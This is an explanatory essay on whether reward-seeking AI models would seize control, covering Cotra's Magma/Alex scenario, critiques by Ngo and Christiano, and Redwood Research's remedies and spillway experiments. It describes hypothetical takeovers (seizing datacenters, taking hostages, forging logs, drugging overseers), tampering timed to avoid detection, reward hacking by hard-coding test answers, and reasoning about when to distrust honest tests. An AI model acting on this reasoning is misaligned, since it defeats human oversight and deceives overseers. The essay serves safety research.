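In the Cold Takes blog essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra argued that a capable enough model would seize control under most interpretations of reward. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing.

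The argument has three steps. If Alex had permanent control of its rewards, it could always give itself the maximum. People can't always do this for it, partly because they make mistakes and partly because training has to reward better work more than worse work. As Alex becomes more capable than its overseers, an attempt to take control becomes more likely to succeed.

For example, suppose that ordinary work earns 0.9 out of a possible 1 and a failed takeover earns 0. An attempt has a higher expected reward once its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. Cotra describes what success could look like under three readings:

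- If Alex cares about the number recorded in one of Magma's datacenters, it could seize the datacenter, edit the number and defend the building against people who want to record a very negative one.
- If it cares about certain people entering a high score, it could take them hostage.
- If it cares about people believing that it does a good job, it could control everything they see, with invented logs and bug reports, or change their beliefs directly with drugs or indoctrination.

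These examples are less relevant to ungraded work than they look, because in Cotra's story the company, Magma, continues to train Alex on how well the deployed copies do their research. She acknowledges that the meaning of "maximising reward" is less clear in deployment but expects reward signals to keep arriving. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, the supplement to her essay, she also thinks it is philosophically unclear what deployed behaviour "would have" scored, but that in practice researchers would probably keep giving rewards, especially if they disliked what Alex was doing.

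The second step of the argument is much weaker without grading. Magma can't give Alex the maximum for everything during training, but a developer that has stopped training loses nothing by doing so.

The answer also depends on which of the three readings applies. In an ungraded session, there is no datacenter entry for Alex to defend, and nobody is entering scores. But customers and managers still form opinions of the work, so a model that wants people to think well of it has the same reason to control what they see as it had during training.

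Ngo's four counterexamples were partly a response to this claim. In them, a model seizes control of its training equipment and then stops or breaks down. He also thought Cotra overstated her case if the effects she described would arise only in models well above human level. He worried mainly about models that care somewhat about reward but seek power because of other goals, which are about things in the world.

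Cotra allows for that possibility, and argues that even if Alex had quite different motives, most of them would be better served if people no longer controlled it. She and Ngo therefore disagree less about whether models might seize power than about whether a goal of reward would be the reason. For ungraded work, Ngo's version seems more plausible, because a model could still pursue money, territory or scientific discoveries after the grading stops.

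Christiano defended Cotra's claim as a prediction about behaviour, which can hold whether or not the model thinks about reward. Training selected a policy that finds creative ways to get a lot of reward across many situations, so he considered "gets a lot of reward" one of the safest predictions about what it will do in a new situation. But you can't draw a definite prediction about an ungraded session from this until you choose a reward*. If you choose resemblance to well-rewarded work, you would expect the model to keep doing ordinary work.

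### Training on deployment sessions

The simplest remedy is for developers to keep grading and training on a random sample of sessions, so that reward still has a clear meaning. Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that developers would do this if reward-seekers would not behave reasonably otherwise.

The sample has to stay random, though. A developer will be tempted to add the sessions that set off alarms, but then the model's behaviour affects the chance that a session is used in training, as in the example with 1 and 90 per cent. Subtracting the average reward of the trained sessions keeps the update in the right direction, but the correction is slow when the developer trains on so few good sessions for comparison.

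Cotra raises a more serious problem, which is that penalties may teach patience. Suppose a model can raise its score from 0.9 to 1 by tampering, and that Magma changes the score to −5 if it finds out later. With a chance d of discovery, tampering has an expected score of

1 × (1 − d) − 5 × d = 1 − 6d

This exceeds 0.9 only when d is below about 1.7 per cent. The penalty therefore removes most tampering but leaves the tampering that Magma is least likely to detect. Alex then pursues what Cotra calls "the final reward that ends up recorded", after all revisions. A takeover quick enough to prevent any revision would still earn the maximum reward.

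Mallen is also concerned that the model may come to treat a long deployment as a single episode if developers reward each action for its contribution to the success of the whole deployment.

### Honest tests

Developers could also use honest tests to find out before deployment whether a model wants reward. In the version Redwood Research describes, developers give the model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, tell it truthfully that they have done so, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

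The difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. Suppose ordinary work in the test earns 0.7, taking a genuine offer earns 1, and taking a false one earns 0 because the developers penalise the model. A reward-seeker should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 70 per cent likely to be genuine. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, it will decline, and the developers can't distinguish it from a model with no interest in reward.

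The model seems likely to doubt a claim that nothing is being graded, since OpenAI warns that models can be suspicious of claims in their context. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train models to trust them, but he isn't sure that either would work. If developers respond to a failed test by training the model on similar tests, it may only learn to stop believing them.

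The result of an honest test also depends on which version of reward* the model has. A model that controls a training process can write any number into the memory that the update code reads. A model that wants to know that its work would satisfy the original grader gains nothing from this, so it could pass the test while pursuing reward in every ordinary session. Developers could offer control of the number, the grader and the update in separate tests, and might then learn something about the model's goal from which offers it accepts. These tests would still miss a model that wants influence in deployment, because it has a reason to refuse every offer.

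### The spillway proposal

Redwood Research's spillway proposal starts from the possibility that flawed training will make a model want high scores no matter what developers do. A dam's spillway releases excess water safely before it can damage the dam. Similarly, Redwood Research wants flawed rewards to strengthen a fairly harmless wish, prepared in advance, instead of a worse one, such as a wish for long-term power.

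The harmless wish is for the developer-set score described earlier, which equals reward in training and is always 1, its maximum, in deployment. The score is deliberately not a stored number, so a model on a customer's laptop has a score of 1 without connecting to a database, and overwriting a file can't raise it.

In the example with the customer's tests, hard-coding the answers and doing honest work would both score 1, so the model's motive to help would decide between them, and it would do the honest work. A takeover couldn't improve on a guaranteed 1 either, as long as the model doesn't value scores above the maximum. Otherwise, it might still want to replace the scoring function with one that returns 1,000,000.

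Redwood Research compares the score to a student's grade. If a teacher records the grade wrongly or loses the gradebook, some students still take pride in having met the rubric. This illustrates well a goal that isn't about a stored number. But it conflicts with the other half of the proposal, because a student who cares about meeting the rubric won't be satisfied when the teacher announces that everybody gets top marks. To be satisfied by a similar announcement, the model has to care about whichever scoring function is currently in use, not the one from training.

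Training can provide some evidence for that reading. Redwood Research suggests occasionally changing the reward function, for example by inverting it, and telling the model about the change in a section of the prompt reserved for true information. A model that follows the current function would then outscore one that follows the old function.

Training the model in the satisfied state itself is harder. If every attempt scores 1, the update has no differences to learn from. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, the first report of experiments on the proposal, suggests guaranteeing a score of at least 0.99 and letting the quality of the work decide the rest. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If a model did better because it was trying to get the last hundredth of a point, the update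 would reinforce that motive as much as if the whole score had depended on it.

The guarantee also has to be believable. In its draft prompt for deployment, Redwood Research promises the model the maximum score "as long as you faithfully attempt to complete the tasks". It then says the model can read its scoring function and see that it gives the maximum unconditionally. These statements aren't quite consistent, and a model that cared about its score might well notice. If the score depends on good behaviour, the model has a reason to make its behaviour look good, which Redwood Research recognises as a drawback.

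Even a small doubt about the promise could give a very capable model reason to attempt a takeover. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure that the promise is true and expects a score of 0.5 if it is false. Its expected score is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, so a takeover would be worth attempting if it were more than 99 per cent likely to secure the maximum score. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that satisfying such wishes makes models more willing to reveal them, but accepts that this is not an indefinitely scalable solution to AI safety.

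### First experiments with the spillway

The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and programming problems in which one test case was wrong. A correct program would fail, but the prompt listed all the tests, so the model could pass by hard-coding the answers.

Before reinforcement learning, the experimenters trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a mild wish for a score of 1. They then gave it a "warm start" on 200 problems, using examples in which PRISM-4 hadn't yet been promised its score and decided to cheat. During reinforcement learning, the prompt described the model as unsatisfied. The final test used problems held out from training, with a prompt stating that the model's score was guaranteed.

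The experimenters compared this with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt itself asks for cheating.

| Method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway with the warm start | about 10% |
| Spillway without the warm start | about 100% |
| Best general request to cheat | about 50% |
| Request that names the exact way to cheat | about 0% |

The comparison favours the spillway, because the models with inoculation prompts had no extra training before reinforcement learning. The request with the best result requires developers to know in advance how the model will cheat, and if they know that, they could often just detect and penalise the cheating.

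It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent reflects a satisfied wish. Readers who commented on *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* pointed out that the model may have learned to cheat when the prompt calls it unsatisfied, and did not carry the habit over to a different prompt. One proposed training and test prompts that differ by only a few words. Another wanted to see the warm start run without the invented documents, to find out whether they contributed anything.

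The warm start may also have helped because it raised cheating under the training prompt to about 40 per cent before reinforcement learning began. That left less cheating to learn, and perhaps less to carry over into the test. The experimenters considered this explanation, but 6 of their 95 runs don't fit it.

They also report that the model didn't acquire quite the wish they intended. The unsatisfied model cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned the full score. That looks more like a habit of cheating than a wish for score, and guaranteeing the score wouldn't stop a habit.

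The experiments also don't address what may be the proposal's main practical weakness. A model that learns its skills by pursuing a score may work less hard once the score is guaranteed. Redwood Research worries that it might stop retrying difficult problems or thinking carefully before it acts. Every training problem in these experiments had a faulty test, so the training taught the model nothing useful that a guaranteed score could have put at risk.
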